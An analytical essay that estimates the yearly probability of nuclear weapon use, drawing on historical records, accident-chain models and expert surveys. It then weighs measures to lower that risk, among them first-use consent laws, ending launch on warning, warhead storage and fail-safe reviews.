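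If the annual probability of nuclear use is a constant p, the chance of 81 years without any is (1 − p)^81. Statisticians usually reject values of p that make this chance smaller than 5 percent, which here are values above 3.6 percent. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives almost the same limit, 3/81 or 3.7 percent.

The record is much less useful for distinguishing between annual risks below that limit. An annual risk of 1 percent would give a 44 percent chance of 81 years without nuclear use, and a risk of 0.1 percent would give a 92 percent chance. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

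Counting each state's years separately gives a looser limit for today's nine nuclear-armed states, 5.2 percent per year, than the 3.7 percent from counting calendar years. The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined 519 years, counting from each state's first test, or from 1967 for Israel. Three divided by 519 gives a limit of 0.58 percent per state per year, which adds up to 5.2 percent for nine states. This is higher than 3.7 percent because there were on average only 6.4 nuclear-armed states over the 81 years. India tested a device in 1974 but did not test again until 1998, and starting its count at the later date barely changes the result.

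One could also count the bombing of Japan as the one nuclear war of the nuclear age. Baum and colleagues did this when that age was 72 years old and got a rate of one in 72 per year, but they explained why it is a poor guide. The United States invented the weapons during the war in which it used them, which cannot happen again, and Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Near misses suggest that the rate could be higher than one in 72, and the risk in any year depends on that year's politics.

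Bayesian statistics can give a best estimate instead of a limit. It starts with a belief about how likely each possible value of p is, then adjusts that belief to fit the evidence. Treating every value of p as equally likely at the start gives an estimate of 1/83, or 1.2 percent, after 81 years without nuclear use. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100 percent and gives 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent. Statisticians recommend both when nothing is known in advance, even though the second estimate is about half the first.

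### Survivorship

If a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be alive to study it. People who study nuclear risk will therefore mostly find no such war in their history, however dangerous the world has been. Baum and colleagues conclude that the risk is higher than the historical frequency.

The strength of 81 years without nuclear war as evidence of safety depends on how many people a war would leave alive. Suppose it would leave one in five. If the annual risk is 1 percent, 44 percent of possible histories have no war in 81 years, but those histories contain 80 percent of the people living at the end, because the others have so few survivors. If the annual risk is 0.1 percent, 92 percent of histories have no war, and they contain 98 percent of the people. Someone living at the end is therefore only 1.2 times as likely to see a record without war at the lower risk.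 Counting histories instead of people would make that record 2.1 times as likely, and so stronger evidence of safety.

This hardly affects the estimate for limited use. If a single bomb had destroyed a city since 1945, billions of people would know about it. The 3.7 percent limit is therefore sound for small nuclear attacks but less so for the largest wars.

Some philosophers doubt the correction even for those. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our being alive after 81 years is some evidence that the danger was small.

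### Accident chains

Near misses are another source of evidence. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that lands on heads if there is a nuclear war. An observer can learn little about the chance of heads from a run of 66 tails. But if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, as in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, heads is probably more likely than the run suggests.

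His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen from how often these first two steps towards a crash occurred that the aircraft was dangerous before anyone had died in it.

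In 2008 Hellman applied this method to a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum and colleagues give his formula as:

yearly rate = initiating events per year × P1 × P2 × P3

P1 is the chance that an initiating event grows into a crisis, P2 the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P3 the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Hellman found three possible initiating events, or 0.06 a year, and one of them had become a crisis. There is no historical basis for estimating P2 and P3, so he tried values from 10 to 50 percent for both. The formula then gives an annual probability of 0.2 to 1 percent for the first use of a weapon and 0.02 to 0.5 percent for full-scale war. Baum and colleagues object that three events are too few, since slightly different luck could have produced none or six.

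In his later chapter, Hellman puts the total risk of a major nuclear war on the order of 1 percent a year. He argues that even a rough figure is useful because the possible values are so far apart. Society could live with a risk of one in 100 million a year, which is about the risk that an asteroid causes human extinction. At 1 percent a year, a child born today who lives for 85 years has a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

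Hellman is right that an order-of-magnitude estimate would be enough for many decisions, but some of his inputs are too weak to support even that. He suggests about a 25 percent chance that submarine B-59 would fire its nuclear torpedo, on the grounds that one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. The evidence for that is poor because accounts of the incident conflict. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Since one of the two was willing to take the risk, Hellman offers 50 percent as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed. But a sample of two people who disagree is compatible with almost any figure from 1 to 99 percent.

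### Lundgren's odds for the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *WHAT ARE THE ODDS?*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a nuclear war had been during the 44 years of the Cold War. To estimate the risk from crises, he began with two opinions about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one third and one half, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren weighted the two views equally, which gave him a starting estimate of 21.3 percent.

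He assumed that war would have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to war. None occurred, which lowered his estimate to 11.5 percent. He then treated all the other Cold War crises combined as equal to one more Cuban crisis. They also passed without a major provocation, so his estimate fell again, to a 7.5 percent chance of war for Cuba and the same for the other crises, or 14.3 percent in total.

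For accidents and false alarms, which he calls mishaps, he used a system of weights. An ordinary mishap counted as 1 during a crisis and 0.5 at other times. A false warning of missile attack counted as 5, because leaders would have had fifteen minutes or less to discover the error. The weights added up to 100 units. Before looking at what happened, he assumed a 10 percent chance per unit that a mishap would be taken for enemy action, which his formula expresses as 0.5/5. One such mistake in 100 units changes this to:

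(0.5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 1.4 percent

He also had to guess how often a mistake would lead to war. His guesses range from 10 percent for an ordinary mishap in calm times to 76 percent for the false alarm of 1979. The result is a 34.9 percent chance of war through mishaps. Including the crises raises the chance to 44.3 percent for the whole Cold War, or about 1.3 percent a year.

The single mistake in this calculation is Petrov's dismissal of a false alarm in 1983. Lundgren counts it as a failure of the Soviet command because Petrov had no hard evidence that the alarm was false and, in Lundgren's view, broke procedure by reporting that it was. Most people would call it a success. Without the incident, the chance of war through mishaps drops to 14.6 percent, and the combined figure falls to about 27 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. Nearly half of the estimated yearly risk therefore depends on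 how one classifies Petrov's decision.

Lundgren then added the possibility of a world war that began with conventional weapons. Nine wars between 1495 and 1945 involved most of the great powers, and he assumed that without nuclear weapons such wars would have continued to start at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. Because none has occurred since 1945, he estimated that nuclear deterrence had prevented about 65 percent of them. He also assumed that 65 percent of any that did break out would turn nuclear. Including this route and an allowance for crises and false alarms that happened not to coincide brings the total to 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

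The coincidence matters a great deal in his model. He gives the Cuban missile crisis a 14.1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. He estimates that the same crisis would have had a 36.9 percent chance after the mid-1970s, when he thinks both sides were under pressure to launch on warning.

Lundgren acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain, with a 95 percent range for mishaps of 3.5 to 78.3 percent. When he halved or doubled seven of his inputs, the 44.3 percent figure fell to 7.3 percent if every change was optimistic and rose to 91.2 percent if every change was pessimistic. He left out irrational leaders, surprise attacks in peacetime, terrorists and unauthorised launches. Barrett and colleagues' average of 1 to 2 percent a year for a mistaken launch is similar to his annual estimate, but both draw on the same few famous false alarms, so neither does much to confirm the other.

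### Do caught errors show danger or safety?

Baum and colleagues model 14 scenarios, six of which begin with a crisis or a conventional war and eight with a false belief that a nuclear attack is under way. They declined to estimate a total probability from their 60 incidents because the inputs would be largely guesswork. Turning incidents into probabilities requires knowing how close each came to war, and specialists disagree about that. In a 2014 study for Chatham House, Patricia Lewis and colleagues see many narrow escapes, while Tertrais thinks no incident since 1945 came close.

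A longer list of incidents would not settle this. Suppose there were 60 in 72 years and people or machines stopped every one. By the shortcut used earlier, the chance that the next one gets through is at most 3/60, or 5 percent. Incidents happen at a rate of 60/72 a year, so the yearly risk is at most:

3/60 × 60/72 = 3/72 = 4.2 percent

The limit does not depend on the number of incidents. It would be the same with 600, because each additional incident is both another error and another successful catch.

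Leaving out NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise also lowers Lundgren's estimate of the chance of war through mishaps only slightly, from 34.9 to 33.2 percent. He counted the exercise as three false warnings. Omitting it removes three chances of war, but it also removes three cases in which nobody mistook a warning for an attack. The estimated chance of a mistake per unit therefore rises from 1.4 to 1.7 percent, which nearly offsets the effect of having fewer warnings.

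The estimate depends much more on how late people caught each error. Suppose an error has to pass three checks to cause a war, and the first check stopped 50 of the 60 incidents, the second stopped nine and the third stopped one. Then one error in six got past the first check, and one in ten of those got past the second. If the third check fails half the time, the chance of war is one in 120 per incident, or 0.7 percent a year. If the first check had stopped all 60, the best estimate would be far lower.

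This is why arguments about individual cases matter. In Podvig's account of the 1983 false alarm, Petrov caught the error early, with several checks still to come, but in Blair's he may have been the last effective check. Tertrais is probably right about most incidents, including the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers recognised as false before any president heard about them. But a few errors caught late are enough to make the risk serious, and the Cuban crisis alone may have included several. Hellman thinks its worst month contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955.

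### What experts and forecasters expect

The largest survey of nuclear specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts, 401 members of the public and 41 "superforecasters" (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

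| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

The median is the middle answer, so it gives little weight to how high the most worried experts' estimates are. A quarter of the experts answered 18.5 percent or more, so the average must be at least 6 percent. The average may be the better guide for deciding how much to spend on preventing a war, because a one-in-five chance that some experts are right about a high risk is a considerable risk.

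The survey also asked about smaller events. The experts' median estimates for the period to 2030 were a 1.0 percent chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation outside a test, a 1.3 percent chance of one ordered in the false belief that an attack was under way, and a 1.0 percent chance of an accidental one. The superforecasters' medians for the same events were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 percent. Adding medians is inexact, but the experts' figures suggest a yearly chance of about 0.5 percent that a weapon explodes outside a test, and the superforecasters' figures suggest about 0.1 percent.

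The median expert would quadruple their forecast of a catastrophe after learning of a deliberate nuclear detonation, raising a 5 percent forecast to 20 percent. Most experts therefore seem to expect that limited nuclear use would usually kill far fewer than 10 million people.

The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2030, and would raise the forecast of a catastrophe by half if it did. A tenth nuclear-armed state would add only a ninth to the risk if all states were equally dangerous, and a quarter in the earlier example of a newcomer with two nuclear-armed enemies. But Williams and colleagues warn that the experts' answers do not measure cause and effect. An expert may think that a world in which Iran gets the bomb is more dangerous for other reasons, such as a recent war.

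Earlier surveys asked different questions and got both higher and lower figures. In 2005, 79 specialists in security and proliferation gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years, equal to 2.2 percent a year. No attack came, but that is weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80 percent chance of none. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 12 nuclear specialists gave a median 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. The median of 88 superforecasters was 4 percent.

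In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* said that a nuclear war followed by famine carried a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission's odds of catastrophe come from that tournament's 2022 forecasts, so they predate the latest wars between India and Pakistan and over Iran.

On a related question that randallburns (2019) posted on the public forecasting site Metaculus, users recently gave a 75 percent chance that no nuclear weapon would explode outside a test before 2035. The remaining 25 percent is equivalent to about 3 percent a year, roughly 30 times the superforecasters' figure for 2030. If the risk had been that high every year since 1945, there would have been only an 8 percent chance of avoiding such an explosion until now, though the users may think the danger has grown.

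Superforecasters earned their name on questions that came up often and had answers within months or a few years. No one can check their skill at predicting nuclear war in the same way. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, that outcome will fit a 1 percent forecast only slightly better than a 5 percent one. The 110 experts are also a limited sample, because few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

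### Twenty orders of magnitude

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, tested how far specialists agree when they consider the same crisis. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton held three workshops in 2024 for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each group read four scenarios set in 2029, in each of which 25 people had already died. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters.

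The scenarios could escalate across five thresholds: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next and could add paths that skipped stages. Multiplying the chances along each path gave the overall probability of a nuclear attack on an American state.

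For one of the scenarios involving China, the highest result was about 100 billion billion times the lowest. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would take eleven seconds on average to occur by one participant's figures, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Kwong and colleagues found no link between participants' fields of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was.

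Multiplication explains part of this. If one person gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance and another gives each step 1 percent, their results are one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Hellman's chains and the fault tree of Barrett and colleagues are vulnerable to the same problem, but the narrow ranges chosen for each step hide it.

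Participants were also more certain than they realised. In discussion they stressed how unpredictable escalation was, but on average their estimates implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would follow the path they considered most likely out of sixteen. They disagreed about which path was most likely, with five to eight different favourites in each scenario.

The Carnegie estimates vary much more than those in the survey by Williams and colleagues, where even the middle half of the experts differed by a factor of about 18. One reason is that Kwong and colleagues asked about specific crises and calculated the final probability themselves, while people who answer a single question about 2045 tend to choose round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 percent. This rounding may explain some of the apparent agreement in surveys. The Carnegie figures also start from a crisis that has already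 killed people, so they can't be converted into a yearly risk without an estimate of how often such crises happen.

Even poor estimates influence governments. Kwong and colleagues quote Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, explaining why Washington hesitated to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said that if the chance of Russian nuclear use rose from 5 to 15 percent, "nothing is more serious".

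### The estimates compared

The table converts each estimate to a yearly figure, assuming a steady risk over its period.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Per year | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare record | Any nuclear use | 1945–2026 | – | Below 3.7% | Changes in risk over time |
| Hellman, 2008 formula | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | One year | 0.02–0.5% | 0.02–0.5% | False alarms in calm times; other states |
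| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | One year | About 1% | About 1% | Difference between limited and full-scale war |
| Lundgren, crises and mishaps | Nuclear war | Cold War | 44.3% | 1.3% | Irrational leaders; unauthorised launches; conventional wars |
| Lundgren, without Petrov | Nuclear war | Cold War | 27% | 0.7% | The same |
| Lundgren, all three routes | Nuclear war | Cold War | 60.9% | 2.1% | Irrational leaders; unauthorised launches |
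| Barrett and colleagues | Mistaken launch, US or Russia | One year | 1–2% | 1–2% | Deliberate attacks; other states |
| Survey of 79 specialists, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | None by design |
| Tournament, 12 specialists | Loss of a tenth of humanity | 2022–2100 | 8% | 0.11% | Smaller wars |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters | Loss of a tenth of humanity | 2022–2100 | 4% | 0.05% | Smaller wars |
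| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million deaths | 2024–2045 | 5% | 0.25% | Smaller attacks |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million deaths | 2024–2045 | 1% | 0.05% | Smaller attacks |
| Metaculus users | Any explosion outside a test | To 2035 | 25% | 3% | None by design |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. The figures of 2 or 3 percent a year are mostly for any nuclear attack or explosion, while those around 0.1 percent are for wars that kill many millions. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in method. Calculations based on close calls give about 1 percent a year even for nuclear war, which is several times what the experts in the 2024 survey expect and about twenty times what the superforecasters expect. These calculations are probably too high, because they count disputed incidents as real brushes with war. The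 superforecasters' estimate may be too low, because they rely on a peaceful record that would be quite likely even if the risk were ten times as high as they think.

A reasonable range for the chance that at least one nuclear weapon is used is therefore about 0.1 to 2 percent a year. The range for a war that kills tens of millions is lower. The invented figure of 0.1 percent per state gives 0.9 percent for nine states, which is within the range for any nuclear use. Over 50 years, the chance of nuclear use is about 5 percent at the bottom of that range and 64 percent at the top.

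## Which measures lower the risk, and what they cost

Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear use to within a factor of ten, but analysts can often tell which of two measures would reduce it more. Most proposals would change one of five quantities.

| Quantity | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Number of nuclear-armed states | Stopping further spread |
| Number of people able to act alone | Withdrawing pre-delegation and short-range weapons; sharing coded locks |
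| Chance of a bad decision or a technical failure | A second official's consent; fail-safe reviews; human control of launch decisions |
| Time to catch an error | Ending launch on warning; storing warheads apart from missiles |
| Chance that a conflict leads to nuclear use | Hotlines; notice of missile launches |

### Where halving a risk helps most

If a state has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent from its leader and 0.01 percent from its commanders, its total risk is 0.11 percent. Halving the leader's risk lowers the total to 0.06 percent, while halving the commanders' risk lowers it only to 0.105 percent, a tenth of the reduction. Even locks that eliminated the commanders' risk would achieve only a fifth as much as halving the leader's.

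Governments have mostly placed limits on military commanders rather than on leaders. A leader can impose locks and two-person rules on subordinates, but limiting the leader's own power usually requires the leader's agreement.

Nine states like this one would have a combined risk of about 1 percent a year. Preventing a tenth state from getting nuclear weapons would avoid adding another 0.11 percentage points, while halving the risk from the leader in all nine would remove 0.45 points. Keeping out one new state therefore reduces risk about as much as halving the leader's risk in two existing ones, or more if the new state would be especially dangerous in its first years.

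### A second person's consent for first use

Two American bills would limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear first strike. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would forbid spending federal money on such a strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, a House bill summarised by Rep. Scott Peters' office, would only require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal.

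Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a reckless first strike may be legal under current law. Under either proposed law, a first strike ordered without the required consent would be plainly illegal, so an officer could refuse it without having to judge the president's sanity.

A second person lowers the risk more if they are independent of the president. In the earlier example, a second person who wrongly agreed one time in ten cut the president's yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. A defence secretary whom the president chose and can dismiss might wrongly agree nine times in ten, which would leave the risk at 0.09 percent. Congress is more independent, but it is slow and cannot easily debate a strike in secret.

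Opponents worry most about protecting allies. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly so that a country planning to invade South Korea or a NATO member has to fear a nuclear response. An invader might fear it less if Congress had to vote. Supporters can answer that an invasion takes days or weeks, which leaves time for a vote, and that few invaders would risk their cities on the chance that Congress would vote no. This answer is stronger for the House bill, under which one official can decide quickly, than for the Senate bill.

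Both bills would still let the president answer a nuclear attack, so a president who believed a false warning could launch thinking he was retaliating. The Senate bill deals with this better because it treats a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. If missiles still in flight do not count as a strike, the bill would also rule out launch on warning. If they do count, the two officials would be relying on the same false data as the president.

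Members of Congress first introduced a version of the Senate bill in 2016, under Barack Obama, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017). The bill's sponsors later urged President Biden, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Markey, to change the policy himself before leaving office, but he did not. The tracking site congress.wiki's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* lists no progress on the current bill since its introduction in January 2025. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

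The war with Iran illustrates how hard it would be to pass a binding limit on nuclear orders. Donald Trump ordered the attack of February 2026 without approval by Congress (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). In June the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to withdraw American troops, but the resolution did not have the force of law and the war went on (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). A president would probably veto a limit on nuclear orders, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, far more than the share that voted for withdrawal in June.

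In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued during the war that both groups should try to block a nuclear order. Without a new law, this depends on which officials are in office, and a president can replace those officials.

### More time to catch an error

A government that waited for a nuclear explosion before retaliating could not start a war over a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimate the average risk of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia at 1 to 2 percent a year. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, few other reforms could remove as much risk. Because their model treats the two countries alike, either could remove about half of the risk by waiting, even if the other did not.

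The usual objection to giving up launch on warning is that an enemy could destroy missiles in silos, whose locations are well known, before they launch. For the United States this is a weak reason to hurry, because a single missile submarine carries roughly 90 warheads and several submarines are always at sea. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, so it could lose more of its force by waiting. A country would also find it difficult to prove that it had given up launch on warning, since a frightened president could go back to it within minutes. The change would be more convincing if planners removed such launches from the book of strike options and crews stopped practising them.

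A smaller step would be to require reports from both satellites and radars even in a crisis. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, this would give leaders about five minutes less to decide, but it would filter out most false alarms when leaders are most likely to believe them.

The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* stated that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, still allows nuclear use in response to reliable data on a missile attack. China is building the sensors that would let it launch on warning, so the number of countries able to do this is growing.

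Storing warheads apart from missiles makes a hasty launch physically impossible and prevents any single crew from firing. If officers need an average of 3.5 minutes to explain a false alarm, as Barrett and colleagues assume, the chance that one is still unexplained after an hour is about one in 28 million. That figure is too precise to trust, but an hour would have been enough to explain every well-known false alarm.

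But in a crisis, both sides might rush to put warheads back on missiles, and the side that finished first could be tempted to strike. Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its warheads in storage. The New START treaty allowed inspections of deployed missiles, but these stopped in 2020 and the treaty has expired. Pakistan still stores its warheads separately, while India and China appear to be moving away from the practice.

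### How a safety measure can backfire

Suppose a state has 50 warheads on launchers scattered around the country, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. To prevent accidents, the state then moves the warheads into five depots. If the attacker also has a 90 percent chance of destroying each depot, the chance of destroying all 50 warheads rises to 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

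Retaliation is now only 41 percent likely. The leader in the earlier example, who expects a defeat half as bad as retaliation, would prefer a first strike to holding back if the chance of retaliation were below about 50 percent. The scattered launchers would deter this leader, but the depots would not.

Whether the depots raise the total risk depends on how often such a leader faces this choice. Suppose they reduce the yearly risk from accidents and mistakes from 0.06 to 0.01 percent, but raise the chance that a severe crisis ends in a first strike from 1 to 5 percent. If such a crisis comes once in 50 years, the yearly risk from crises rises from 0.02 to 0.1 percent. The total then rises from 0.08 to 0.11 percent, even though years without a crisis are safer. The depots would lower the total risk if they raised the chance of a first strike in a crisis to less than 3.5 percent.

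The state could avoid much of this danger by using more depots. With 20, the attacker's chance of destroying them all falls to 12 percent. A state with submarines at sea could store the warheads of its land-based missiles with little danger, because the submarines could still retaliate. Storing warheads therefore suits the United States better than Pakistan.

### Commanders and short-range weapons

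Withdrawing pre-delegation reduces the number of people who can start a nuclear war, but it may leave nobody able to retaliate if an attack kills the leader. A government could compromise by allowing commanders to launch only after a nuclear explosion on its territory, or only if two of them agree.

The second compromise can greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful launch while only slightly weakening the ability to retaliate. In the earlier example of ten North Korean commanders, each with a 1 percent chance of misusing their launch authority during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch was nearly 10 percent. Requiring any two to agree would lower it to about 0.4 percent. If each commander has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that enough survive to retaliate falls only from 99.9 to 98.9 percent. However, survivors may be unable to reach each other, and one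 false report could mislead all ten. North Korea has instead written into its constitution that Kim Jong Un may delegate his authority.

Short-range nuclear weapons have to be near the fighting, which creates pressure to delegate the authority to use them. The largest withdrawal of these weapons began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take those on surface ships ashore. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither leader waited to negotiate a treaty, so the withdrawal was quick, but there were no inspections to confirm it.

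Pakistan has a strong objection to doing the same. It fears a large Indian ground attack, and a threat to use a small weapon on the battlefield is easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities. But a longer-range missile can also deliver a small warhead from a base far from the front. With such missiles, Pakistan could keep much of its threat without giving a weapon to a commander who is under fire and about to lose it.

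Current policy is mostly moving towards more such options. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing short-range weapons in Belarus, and the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony by the senior official Elbridge Colby that the Pentagon is "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President". Officials argue that a wider choice strengthens deterrence, but it may also make a limited strike easier to order, because the American procedure is faster for options that planners have already prepared.

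### Hotlines, launch notices and talks

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. A hotline can help leaders correct a mistake only if someone uses it and the other side believes the message. India reportedly did not use its military hotline when its missile flew into Pakistan in 2022. In 2025, the two countries' directors of military operations agreed on a ceasefire by telephone. Hotlines are cheap and do not weaken anyone's forces, so the main danger is relying on them too much.

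Advance notice of missile launches prevents some false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of launches of long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009. India and Pakistan have given notice of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. No country can give advance notice of an accidental launch. Notices also have to reach the right people, and Russian radar crews never saw the one Norway sent before its rocket launch in 1995.

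The United States and China have no standing agreement of this kind, so negotiating one would be a practical first task for the dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen in November 2026. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains only two sentences on nuclear weapons and sets no date for talks. One encouraging sign is that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's traditional condition for arms control talks, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But China stopped its last talks with Washington, held in 2023, after a single meeting, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

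New limits on American and Russian weapons are no further along. When New START expired in February, the two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Those six months have passed, and in September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). A new cap on warheads would limit the size of a war more than the chance of one. The inspections and data exchanges that usually come with a cap might do more to prevent war, by giving planners less reason to assume the worst.

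### Sharing safety technology

Older nuclear-armed states could help newer ones avoid some accidents by teaching them how to build safer warheads, screen personnel and lock weapons. Scott Sagan warns that such help could encourage the newer states to keep weapons on high alert. A government that stores its warheads in pieces may feel safe enough to assemble them once it has good locks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assembled weapon without a lock is 50 times as likely to cause a disaster as one stored in pieces, and that a lock removes nine-tenths of that risk. A country that added locks but also began storing its weapons assembled would then make each weapon five times as dangerous as it was in pieces. India has recently moved in this direction, relying more on coded locks as it has stored more missiles with warheads attached, although nobody has shown that the locks caused the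 change in storage.

Donors can reduce the problem by sharing measures that make stored weapons safer, such as better guards and explosives that do not go off in a fire, and withholding features that make deployed weapons more convenient. After 2001 the United States reportedly spent about $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, mostly on training and equipment for guards. American officials debated offering coded locks but doubted that the law allowed it, and Pakistani officers feared that foreign locks might contain a hidden off switch. No publicly known programme shares such locks with India, Pakistan or North Korea today.

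### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of a country's nuclear systems for ways an accident, mistake or unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. A state can carry one out without a treaty and without making its forces easier to destroy. An American review in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, contributed to the decision to put coded controls on missile submarines. Congress ordered another review in 2021.

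Such reviews help only if governments act on the findings. Sandia's engineers reported serious safety problems in 1974, but doubts about one missile's warhead lasted until 1990. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a government has acted, because the findings are secret. A favourable review could also make officers complacent.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new kind of review in every nuclear-armed state. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Both assumptions may be wrong for artificial intelligence. AI can influence nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis and targeting, even if no machine can launch a weapon.

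Promises of human control over nuclear weapons are limited. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Shenzhen declaration does not mention it. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

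The head of American nuclear forces said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as Daryl Kimball noted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was describing data analysis, so he did not break any promise about launch decisions. A more useful promise would require officers to tell a leader which parts of a warning came from an AI system, and to check those parts against another source.

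### Stopping further spread

Inspections, export controls and security guarantees all make a tenth nuclear-armed state less likely, but all have drawbacks. A US guarantee can persuade an ally such as South Korea that it does not need its own nuclear weapons, but also commits the United States to fight in a war that might turn nuclear.

Force has the most serious drawbacks. If a tenth nuclear-armed state would add 0.11 percentage points of risk a year, delaying it for ten years avoids about 1.1 points. An attack that delayed its nuclear programme by that long would still raise the overall risk if the attack had more than a 1.1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. An attack could also raise the risk by convincing the country's leaders that they need a weapon, as the wars with Iran may have done.

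The main treaty against further spread is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and five nuclear-armed members have promised to pursue disarmament. Countries without the weapons complain that the five have not kept their promise. The treaty's last three review conferences, including the one in 2026, failed, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty still binds its members, but repeated failure makes it harder for them to agree on stronger inspections or a common response to a country that leaves.

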